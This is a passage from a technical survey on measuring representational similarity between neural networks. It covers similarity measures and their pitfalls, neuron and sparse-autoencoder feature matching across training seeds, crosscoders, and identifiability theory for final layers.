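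Researchers often introduce a further bias by comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another and reporting only the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances for a high score to arise by accident, and two 24-layer networks give 576.

**Dominant directions.** A few high-variance directions that two layers share can make a similarity score high even when all the other directions differ. For example, two layers with 100 directions each might share one direction with a standard deviation of 10, while the other 99 are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. With plenty of inputs, linear CKA is 10,000 / 10,099, or about 0.99, while normalised Procrustes similarity is 0.50 and mean CCA is 0.01.

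Real networks have this kind of structure to some extent. Kornblith and colleagues compared two image classifiers trained from different starting weights on ten classes of photographs. In a late layer with 64 neurons, the classifiers shared a space of only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. A high CKA score for such a layer may therefore show little more than that both networks separate the classes. Klabunde and colleagues report that in language models such as BERT, a few neurons often have a much higher mean and variance than the rest, which distorts the angles between inputs. Standardising every neuron to the same variance corrects this but also discards information about scale that may be meaningful.

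**Outliers.** Changing the activations for a single input can strongly affect CKA, as Klabunde and colleagues note. This happens because each entry in XXᵀ is the dot product of two inputs' activations, and the normalisation squares these entries. If one input's activations are ten times as large as usual, the square of its similarity to itself is 10,000 times as large as usual. Rank-based RSA limits this effect because it uses only the order of the distances.

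Two networks can have different similarity tables just because their neurons divide up a symmetrical set of inputs at different points. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) illustrates this with four neurons that encode an angle. Their preferred angles are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron's activation falls from 1 at its preferred angle to 0 at 90 degrees away.

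Suppose one network's neurons prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and we test it on those same angles. Each angle activates exactly one neuron, so the activation vectors for any two different angles have a dot product of 0. In a second network, all the preferred angles are shifted by 45 degrees. Each test angle now activates two neurons at 0.71, and neighbouring test angles share one active neuron, so their activation vectors have a dot product of 0.5. Linear CKA between the two networks on these four angles is 0.82, even though a linear readout can recover the angle perfectly from either network and the task favours neither arrangement.

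The researchers found the same effect after training 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated versions of a handwritten character. Among those with 15 active hidden neurons, CKA between two networks fell steeply as the offset between their preferred angles grew (a correlation of −0.91). The offset was not clearly related to reconstruction error. In the simple model, the effect shrinks rapidly as the number of neurons grows, provided each neuron still responds to the same range of angles. But training can keep the effect large by making many neurons respond alike or leaving all but a few silent.

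Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth call this a confound but don't always consider it an error. The networks perform equally well and do arrange the inputs differently, so they meet the usual definition of representational multiplicity unless one treats such shifts as trivial. Standard measures can't do that, and building one that can would require knowing the symmetries of the inputs in advance.

### Tests of the measures themselves

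There is no independent record of how similar two networks are, so these measures must be tested indirectly. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a convolutional network from different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they checked whether the layer with the highest similarity score in another copy was the one in the same position. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, 9.9% with SVCCA and 1.4% with mean CCA. Picking at random would be correct roughly 10% of the time.

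This result helped make CKA popular, but it doesn't show that CCA always fails. When the researchers repeated the test on Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) whose layers all had the same width, every measure did better than chance. The test also checks only whether a measure can tell layers apart. A measure could pass it easily and still miss differences between the same layer in two networks, which are what representational multiplicity is about.

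In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran a broader set of six tests on 24 measures, using networks for images, language and graphs (data about connected items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of the tests used networks that differed only in training seed, to check whether less similar representations went with larger differences in accuracy or in outputs. For another, they trained groups of networks on data with an artificial clue that gave away the correct answer to varying degrees, then checked whether a measure could distinguish networks that relied on the clue from those that didn't. The other three tests varied the training labels, the alterations to the training data, and the distance between layers.

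No measure did best for all three types of data. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. Jaccard similarity of nearest neighbours did best for images, although few earlier studies had used it. Orthogonal Procrustes was consistently in the top half, while SVCCA and RSA did not stand out. A measure's score on a single test could also vary widely between networks. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, CKA scored 1.00 at detecting reliance on the artificial clue in an image classifier, but only 0.38 in a BERT model that classified film reviews.

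The results also depended on how the data were prepared. The ReSi benchmark tested two versions of Procrustes that differed only in whether they first scaled each table to the same overall size, and they often gave different results. In the image classifier, for example, the version with scaling had a 0.24 correlation with differences in outputs, compared with 0.10 for the version without.

These tests are most informative about differences that affect behaviour. A measure does well on the output test if its scores follow the networks' predictions, so it gets no credit for detecting a difference that leaves every prediction unchanged. The researchers acknowledge a related weakness in the tests based on training conditions, since networks trained in the same way, with the same behaviour, may still work differently inside. All the tests except the layer test used only the last hidden layer,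 so the rankings may not apply to earlier layers.

### Baselines that give a score meaning

A similarity score is hard to interpret on its own. Klabunde and colleagues note that a cosine similarity of 0.95 seems high but still corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. Mutlu reported an average score of 0.86 for pairs of digit classifiers, which could be high or low depending on what unrelated networks would score on the same images.

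Shuffling the inputs gives a baseline for no relationship. Gröger and colleagues keep one table of activations fixed, randomly reorder the rows of the other so that the inputs no longer match, and recalculate the score. They repeat this 200 times and find a threshold, τ, that unrelated representations would exceed at most 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

corrected score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

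or zero if the observed score is below τ. With an observed score of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.56, the corrected score is 0.32. If a study reports the best match among many layers, each shuffle must go through the same search, with the same reordering for every layer of a network. For CKA alone, a debiased formula corrects for small samples without any shuffling.

Networks trained on the same task can easily beat this baseline. Any two accurate digit classifiers must separate the ten digits, which is enough to make their similarity tables resemble each other. A stricter test would shuffle images only within each digit, so that a 3 swaps places only with another 3. The shuffled score would then include the similarity that comes from separating the digits, and only a score above it would show that the networks arrange individual images alike. Mehrer and colleagues found that their networks were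 much more alike in how they arranged categories than in how they arranged individual images, which suggests that this distinction matters.

Some similarity between networks comes from the pictures alone, because two pictures that are almost identical pixel by pixel will usually produce similar activations even in a network with random weights. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different image collections had similar early layers, and that both were much less similar to untrained networks. Much of the similarity must therefore come from training, not just from the images or the architecture.

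Researchers also need to know how large a difference is worth noticing. They can estimate measurement error by recalculating the score for a pair of networks on several different samples of inputs. If the score ranges from 0.83 to 0.89 across samples, a gap of 0.02 between two pairs of networks means little unless both pairs were compared on the same inputs. Comparing a network with itself on the same inputs doesn't measure this error, because the score is always perfect. Comparisons between different layers give a sense of scale. If the same layer in two networks is no more alike than neighbouring layers are, changing the seed has made a substantial difference by that measure.

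## Matching individual neurons and features

Two layers can get a perfect whole-layer score even if no neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. Suppose one network has two neurons, a and b, whose activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A second network has neurons c = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2. The second layer is a rotated copy of the first, so linear CKA is 1, but the correlation between any neuron in one network and any neuron in the other is only about 0.71 in magnitude. In a layer of 64 such neurons, a rotation can mix all the neurons equally, so that none of these correlations exceeds 0.125 in magnitude.

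In both examples, the layers span the same space, because every neuron in one is a weighted sum of the neurons in the other, but they divide that space along different axes. The choice of axes may be less arbitrary in real networks, because the non-linear step acts on each neuron separately and so makes training more likely to produce some axes than others. Researchers have to compare individual neurons to find out how strong this effect is.

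### Pairing neurons by correlation

The usual method runs both networks on the same inputs and calculates the correlation between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other. Correlation ignores a neuron's average activation and its scale, so a neuron still matches a copy of itself with activations twice as large. The harder step is choosing the pairs. Suppose two networks have two neurons each, with these correlations:

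| | Neuron B1 | Neuron B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Neuron A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Taking the highest correlation first pairs A1 with B1, which leaves A2 with B2 and gives a total correlation of 1.0. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total without trying every pairing.

Many-to-one matching pairs each neuron in network A with its best match in network B, even if that match is already paired with another neuron. Here A1 and A2 would both be paired with B1, for a total of 1.7. This is quicker to compute and avoids forcing a neuron into a bad match, but it can hide that network B has fewer neurons for a property. Either method gives every neuron a partner, so researchers also need a cut-off below which a pair doesn't count as a match.

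### From convergent learning to universal neurons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, applied both methods to four image classifiers modelled on AlexNet, an influential early convolutional network. Only the starting weights differed, and all four networks reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy on ImageNet. The researchers correlated the neurons (here, filters that scan the whole image) over ImageNet's validation images. In the first network, the share of neurons with no one-to-one match above 0.5 in the second network varied greatly by layer:

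| Convolutional layer | Neurons without a match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

One-to-one and many-to-one matching gave most first-layer neurons the same partner. Where the partners differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of neurons to represent the same subspace. If one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

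To test whether a few neurons together could match a neuron that one alone could not, they then trained a linear map to predict each neuron in one network from the neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the map's weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons were enough to predict each target neuron with an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty and about 0.52 under the heaviest penalty. From this they concluded that networks learn the same small subspaces but use different axes within them.

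The evidence for that conclusion is much weaker beyond the first layer. In the second layer, the error was 0.39, about three-quarters of its value under the heaviest penalty, so the map left most of the activation unpredicted. In the third to fifth layers, the map predicted poorly even with no penalty, and the researchers could not tell whether the representations really differed or the map had trained badly.

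Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, searched for groups of neurons, one in each network, that span the same subspace. This is a more demanding test than CKA, because two groups match only if each can closely reproduce every neuron in the other. Convolutional layers from networks with different starting weights were less similar than the researchers had expected.

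The largest study of this kind on language models is by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds, using neuron activations on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron in the first copy, they found the most correlated neuron anywhere in each of the other four. They then subtracted a baseline, which was the best correlation available after applying a random linear mix, approximately a rotation, to each layer of the other model:

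excess correlation of neuron i = average over the other models of (highest correlation with any neuron − highest correlation with any mixed neuron)

The baseline removes correlations that would exist whatever axes the other network used. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledged was arbitrary. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a language model from another family. Larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation because Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small.

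These percentages are far below the 83% of first-layer neurons that had a match in AlexNet, but the standard is much stricter. For example, a neuron with a mixed baseline of 0.3 needs an average correlation above 0.8 with its partners. The tasks and architectures also differ.

The neurons that passed were unusually easy to interpret. Many activate for one word, and 18 of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds to the letter and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to a comma in the previous position, to medical text or to places in Canada. A neuron with a counterpart in one of the other copies usually had one in all four. Averaged over all neurons, the best correlation was only 0.049 higher in the most similar copy than in the least similar one.

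*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% of them remained universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly worsened the models' predictions. Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons typically have unusually large weights, which may explain part of that effect.

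If only a few percent of neurons recur across networks, then the networks either encode mostly different properties or encode similar properties along different directions in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues see their result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most purposes. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have increasingly used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for features instead of studying single neurons.

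### Matching the units of sparse autoencoders

An SAE takes a vector of activations h and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), then ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z lists the activations of the SAE's units, σ sets most of them to zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps only the k largest activations. Each unit has an encoder vector, which determines when the unit is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

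If two SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same network, their vectors lie in the same space, so researchers can match units by the cosine similarity of their vectors. The usual cut-off is a cosine of 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so such matches are very unlikely to arise by chance. But 46 degrees is still a wide angle, and two matched units may not respond to exactly the same inputs.

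Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match units between SAEs, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a unit as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. For SAEs with about 131,000 units, trained on one feedforward layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, 30% of units were shared.

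For sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 33,000 units trained on Pythia-160M, 42% of the units in one run reappeared in another. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on this model and found that about 35% of the units in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every unit had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each of the other runs, only about 1% would have remained unmatched. So some units must recur in nearly every run while others hardly ever do.

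A unit can have a convincing explanation and still not recur in a second SAE. One such unit responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written explanation of it scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would be active. Its assigned match in the other SAE responded to something unrelated, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.10.

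*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates how likely each unit is to reappear across training runs. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 units, of which 64 could be active at once. For every unit in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a unit with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75. About 52% of units were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

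Unstable units had little effect on the reconstruction. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable units for every stable unit to make the comparison fair. Even then, removing unstable units barely changed the share of variance the SAE explained, while removing stable ones reduced it substantially. GPT-2's next-word predictions showed the same pattern. Unstable units also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable units.

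Yet directions that summarise the decoder vectors of the unstable units in one SAE summarise those in other SAEs almost as well. This suggests that the unstable units share a region of the space, but the evidence needs some caution because the region is large. Its effective dimension is about 60% of the 768 available, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance in any set of directions.

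A small simulation makes the proposed mechanism more plausible. It used artificial activations in 32 dimensions, built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Units for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, though the SAEs recovered the region those features occupy. A feature can therefore be present in the activations without having its own unit, because many choices of axes within the plane reconstruct the data about equally well.

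### Why 30% and 0.75 are not comparable

Both figures estimate how much of one SAE's dictionary reappears in another. Averaging a reappearance rate over units gives the same number as averaging the share of matched units over pairs of runs, so 0.75 means that a second SAE contains, on average, a match for 75% of the units in the first. The two figures are still hard to compare because almost everything else about them differs.

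| | Paulo and Belrose | *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Units in each SAE | about 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Vectors that must match | encoder and decoder | decoder only |
| Partner | same one-to-one partner on both | any unit |
| Result | 30% | 0.75 |

Requiring a match on both encoder and decoder vectors can greatly reduce the share of units that count as matched. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) measured this share with and without the requirement for the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. When they compared only decoder vectors, 48% of units had a match above 0.7, compared with 1.7% under Paulo and Belrose's stricter definition. Requiring one-to-one matches seems to matter much less. For the GPT-2 SAEs, the Hungarian algorithm and the simpler many-to-one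 rule matched nearly the same units.

Dictionary size also has a large effect. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), SAEs retrained with a new seed shared 91.8% of their units at a dictionary size of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. The largest SAEs also allowed more units to be active at once, and Paulo and Belrose found that this lowers the overlap. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with 15 units, and an average of 93.3% matched across five retrainings.

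Both studies presented the training data to every SAE in the same order, so their runs were not fully independent. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which also used a fixed order, warns that this probably makes seeds easier to match. Varying the order as well as the seed would probably lower both figures.

### The repeat-measurement baseline

Each of these experiments keeps the network fixed and retrains the SAE, so the variation comes entirely from the SAEs. If two SAEs trained on one copy of Llama share only 30% of their units, a 30% overlap between SAEs trained on two different networks is no evidence that the networks differ.

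The repeat-measurement baseline is the difference a method measures when it is run twice on the same network. Suppose two SAEs trained on network A share 60% of their units, two trained on network B share 64%, and an SAE from A shares 45% with an SAE from B. The average overlap within a network is 62%, so the overlap between networks is about 17 percentage points lower than retraining alone would explain. If the overlap between networks had also been 62%, the method would have detected no difference between them.

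For this comparison to be fair, the baseline must use the same matching rule, dictionary size, amount of training, and treatment of seeds and data order as the comparison between networks. A shared seed, for example, can make results misleading. An earlier study matched SAE units across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection of SAEs that had all started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think the study's positive results probably depended on that shared seed.

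Cosine similarity usually cannot provide the baseline, because separately trained networks do not share axes. Researchers can instead match units by their activations on the same inputs, but then they must measure the baseline with activations too, so they could not use the 30% and 0.75 figures.

Researchers can also compare units by removing each one and measuring how the output changes. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the output, as well as how many have a high cosine similarity. In DINOv2, the share of pairs with the same effect rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The study compares SAEs trained with different seeds, but two classifiers with the same classes also have comparable outputs, so a version of the test could work between networks.

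Direct neuron matching mostly avoids the problem because researchers read neurons straight from the network, and a second reading on the same inputs gives identical activations. The low match rates in AlexNet and GPT-2 therefore reflect real differences between training runs, although the runs may differ only in their choice of axes.

### Features in separately trained networks

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs trained on different language models, such as Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. They paired each unit with the most correlated unit in the other model and discarded poor pairs, including those that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces. They then used SVCCA and RSA to test whether the remaining units were arranged similarly in both models. The scores for middle layers were high,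 and far above those for random pairings.

An appendix reports how similar SAEs are when they are trained on the same network with different seeds. For two SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, the average SVCCA score between matching layers was only 0.376, where a perfect match would score 1. The same procedure gave 0.94 on a one-layer model trained on children's stories. This baseline therefore varies widely with the SAE and the network.

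This makes it hard to say how much the language models differ. The Pythia SAEs in the repeat test were trained on 100 million tokens and those in the main comparison on about 8 billion, so the 0.376 doesn't apply to the main comparison. The main comparison also kept only 20% to 30% of pairs. The discarded units might be missing from the second model, or an SAE retrained on the first model might have missed them too. The evidence that the models are similar is stronger. Retraining noise would tend to lower the similarity scores, and Lan and colleagues found very little similarity between SAEs on a trained Pythia-70M and SAEs on one with random weights.

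In *PhysSAE*, Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) used a design that could separate the two sources of variation. They studied small networks trained to solve physical equations, such as the heat equation. For each of six equations they trained three networks from different seeds, and for each network three SAEs from different seeds, making 54 SAEs in all. Units matched poorly across SAE seeds, with a mean cosine of about 0.35. This is not much better than chance, since a random direction in a layer of 128 neurons would have a cosine of about 0.27 with the closest of 512 others.

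When Patil and colleagues removed the unit that best tracked a physical quantity, however, the network's output changed in a confined region of space and time, and the degree of confinement was stable across network seeds. This property of the features therefore recurs between networks, even though the individual units don't recur between SAEs. With a baseline of 0.35, their SAEs could hardly have shown whether two networks share individual features.

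A crosscoder avoids the matching step by training one dictionary on two networks together. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, reconstruct the activations of networks A and B on an input x as

x̂_A = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ^A and x̂_B = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ^B

Both sums use the same unit activations fᵢ(x), but each network has its own decoder vectors. A unit belongs to A alone if its decoder vector is long for A and almost zero for B, and the networks share it if both vectors are long.

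They applied this to two five-layer language models trained separately on about a billion tokens. One was an ordinary (dense) network and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. In the final crosscoder, 18,940 units were classified as shared, 3,226 as specific to the dense network and 910 as specific to the mixture of experts. The criterion for shared units is fairly loose, since a unit qualifies if its vector in one network is 60% as long as in the other.

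Chaudhari and colleagues found that the two decoder vectors of many "shared" units had a cosine near zero, and concluded that a standard crosscoder overstates what the networks have in common. The cosines alone don't establish this, because without common axes, even a perfectly shared feature could have perpendicular vectors in the two networks. The researchers then required some units to use the same vector in both networks, which is the only reason those units had a cosine near 1.

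*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) scales the approach up to pairs such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and includes a version that reserves some units for each model. The researchers tested units that might explain differences in behaviour by changing a unit's activation and observing the effect. This can confirm that a feature influences the model that has it, but not that the other model lacks the feature, because a second crosscoder might find it in both.

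Crosscoders need their own test of how consistently they learn the same units across training runs, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides a template. It trains each crosscoder from three seeds, matches units between runs by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, and averages the share that match over all pairs of runs. An easy additional check would be to train a crosscoder on a network and a rotated copy of it. The two networks contain identical information, so any unit that appeared to belong to only one would be an error of the method.

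### More repeatable autoencoders and their cost

A more repeatable SAE raises the overlap expected from retraining, which makes smaller differences between networks detectable. The simplest way to make an SAE more repeatable is to change the rule that limits how many units are active. For the GPT-2 SAEs, an older design with a penalty on total activation left 0.3% to 0.6% of units unstable, compared with about 10% for the main TopK design, but it explained 83% to 86% of the variance in the activations instead of 89%. Longer training also helps, but the unstable share levelled off at about 8% even after 10 billion tokens.

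Weight regularisation adds a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights:

loss = reconstruction error + λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

Jedryszek and Crook found that, in TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, this raised the proportion of active units that met the strict definition of shared from under 2% to about 35%. However, most units stopped working. With 40 units active at a time, only 1,699 of the original 16,384 still worked. The number of shared units therefore rose much less than the proportion did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

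The surviving units were also harder to explain. Of 300 sampled from the regularised SAE, 115 had no valid automatic explanation, whereas all 300 from the ordinary SAE had one. Among units with an explanation, adding the unit's direction to the network's activations changed the generated text in the expected way 13.0% of the time for the regularised SAE, compared with 6.3% for the ordinary SAE. Counting the 115 unexplained units as failures would reduce the 13.0% to 8.0%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer units and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 units would learn similar units, but they did not test this.

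*Aligned Training* (2026) limits how much an SAE unit's encoder and decoder vectors can differ, which gives different seeds less freedom to reach different solutions. In SAEs with about 65,000 units for Gemma 2 2B, this significantly increased the average cosine similarity between each unit and its nearest neighbour in a retrained SAE.

Pooling avoids the loss of reconstruction quality but requires more computation. In the GPT-2 study, researchers collected units from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE of the original size from the units that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable units. The further training made some units less stable again, which suggests that a few directions that vary between seeds are useful for reconstruction.

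## What equal outputs imply for the final layer

Measurements can compare two networks only on the inputs researchers try, but for a common kind of network, theory covers every possible input. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for all inputs, their last hidden layers must match up to an invertible linear map. This property is called identifiability, meaning that the outputs determine the representation apart from a stated class of transformations. Real networks agree only approximately, and whether their last hidden layers must still nearly match up to a linear map depends on how one measures the disagreement between their outputs.

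### When the outputs are identical

The result applies to networks that compute probabilities from dot products. For an input x, the last hidden layer produces a list of m activations, f(x), called the input embedding. Each label y has its own list of m weights, g(y), called the label embedding. Their dot product is the label's logit, and the network turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

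where the sum runs over all labels y′. As Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, explain, this family includes many image classifiers, where the labels are classes, and language models such as GPT-2, where the labels are the possible next tokens.

The simplest case has one hidden neuron and two labels, like the apple classifiers that responded to redness and roundness. The logarithm of the odds of "apple" is then the neuron's activation multiplied by a fixed number. If two networks give every picture the same probability, one neuron's activation must be a fixed multiple of the other's. Redness and roundness are not fixed multiples of each other, because the whole apple and the cut apple are equally red but not equally round. The two networks therefore can't give the same probabilities for all of these pictures,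 although they can give the same yes-or-no answers.

With more neurons, the argument also needs a **diversity condition**, which requires the labels and the inputs to use every dimension of the layer. If the layer has m dimensions, there must be m + 1 labels such that subtracting one label's embedding from the others leaves m linearly independent differences. The same must hold for the embeddings of some m + 1 inputs. The condition therefore requires more labels than dimensions, which the smallest GPT-2 model easily has, with about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions.

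The proof starts by choosing one label, y₀, as a reference. Dividing the probability of any other label by that of y₀ cancels the denominator, so

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If a second network, with embeddings f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities, the right-hand side must also be the same for both networks. Writing this equation for m labels and stacking the results gives

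Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x)

where the columns of L are the m differences between label embeddings in the first network, and those of L′ are the differences in the second. The diversity condition allows us to choose labels that make L invertible, so

f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ

The matrix A depends only on the label embeddings, so the same linear map works for every input. The half of the condition about the inputs ensures that A is invertible.

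Under the diversity condition, the final representations of two networks with identical outputs can differ only by an invertible linear map that the output weights cancel out. This holds even for networks with different architectures, as long as they have the same labels and the same number of dimensions in the last hidden layer. Linear classifiers can extract the same information from either layer, but individual neurons and the distances between inputs' representations may differ.

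Many ordinary image classifiers don't meet the condition. Mutlu's digit classifier has 128 neurons in its last hidden layer but only ten classes, which give at most nine independent differences. Identical outputs would therefore determine only nine weighted combinations of the 128 activations, up to a linear map, and variation in the other 119 dimensions would not affect the outputs. The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer, and extending it to earlier layers is an open problem.

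### Almost identical outputs are not enough

Identifiability theory usually assumes unlimited data and training that reaches the best possible solution, as Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out. With finite data and training time, two networks will almost never produce exactly the same probabilities. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input it is

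KL = Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

summed over the labels and then averaged over inputs. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Each term is weighted by the first network's probability for that label, so a disagreement about a very unlikely label can have almost no effect on the total.

Two networks can therefore have a tiny KL divergence and completely different representations. Suppose the last hidden layer has two dimensions, and the embeddings of five labels point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, in the order A, B, C, D, E. Every input embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as the embedding of its correct label. A second network is the same, except that the order is A, D, B, E, C. Both networks classify every input correctly.

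No linear map can turn one arrangement into the other. An invertible linear map can rotate, flip, stretch or skew the plane, but it keeps neighbouring directions next to each other, and no two labels that are neighbours in the first network are neighbours in the second. If the five classes are equally common, mean CCA between the two sets of input embeddings is exactly zero.

The networks' outputs differ only in how they rank the wrong labels. For an input from class A, the most likely wrong labels are B and E in the first network, and C and D in the second. Lengthening the label embeddings brings the outputs closer together, even though the input embeddings stay the same. When the label embeddings have length 3, each of the two most likely wrong labels gets a probability of about 10%, and the KL divergence between the outputs is 0.65. At length 18, each gets about four in a million, and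 the KL divergence is 0.00016.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any final layer with at least two dimensions and more labels than dimensions. They also built pairs of this kind in two dimensions, by permuting the clusters of input embeddings along with their labels, and measured how similar they were:

| Length of label embeddings | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
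| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

This is consistent with the identifiability theorem, because the KL divergence approaches zero but never reaches it. If each input has only one correct label, the log loss of both networks also approaches zero as the label embeddings grow. Training two networks to near-zero log loss therefore doesn't guarantee that their final representations are similar.

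A similar rearrangement occurs in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained ten classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. They used a standard design, ResNet18, but reduced the final representation to two dimensions. Images from each class formed a cluster. The automobile and truck clusters were neighbours in all ten networks, as were cat and dog. Other neighbours varied between networks; airplane and bird were adjacent in five, but the frog cluster lay between them in four others.

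One pair of these networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean CCA of only 0.55. The truck cluster was between automobile and ship in one network, and between automobile and horse in the other. This pair shows that networks with nearly equal loss can have different representations. But their output distributions were not nearly equal, since the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, higher than for any pair in the table.

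The two-dimensional layer also makes such rearrangements of the class clusters more likely to affect CCA similarity. With nine or more dimensions, the centres of ten clusters can be linearly independent except that they sum to zero. A linear map could then put the centres in any order without changing the CCA similarity. Any remaining difference would have to come from how the networks arrange images within each class.

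### Distances that limit how much representations can differ

To rule out pairs like these, a measure of output difference has to be sensitive to the probabilities of unlikely labels. Nielsen and colleagues proposed the **log-likelihood variance distance**, which compares logarithms of probabilities. On a log scale, the gap between 0.001 and 0.000001 is as large as the gap between 1 and 0.001.

The main part of the calculation takes a label's log probability in each network, divides it by a measure of how much that network's log probabilities vary, and finds the standard deviation of the difference across inputs. A similar calculation compares the networks across labels for a chosen set of inputs. The distance is the largest of the resulting values. (Two further terms, which had a weight of only 0.00001 in the experiments, are needed to make it a true mathematical distance.)

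Under conditions similar to diversity, if this distance is at most ε, then a measure of representational difference that runs from 0 to 1 is at most 2mε, where m is the number of dimensions. This bound is useful only when ε is below 1/(2m), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00065 for 768. The distance was about 1.32 for every pair in the table, however small the KL divergence, and about 1.55 for the CIFAR-10 pair. The new distance therefore reflects a difference that KL divergence does not, but the bound is not useful for any of these pairs.

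Nielsen and colleagues also used this distance to test whether wider networks are more alike. They scattered 20,000 points around the origin of a plane and assigned classes by angle, so that each class occupied two opposite slices of a circle. For hidden layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 neurons, they trained 20 networks with two-dimensional final representations and kept those with over 90% accuracy.

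With four or six classes, as the networks got wider, the average distance between them and the spread of that distance both fell, and their final representations became more similar. The trend was the same with 10 and 18 classes. This fits the earlier observation in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that larger models and datasets bring representations closer to a linear match.

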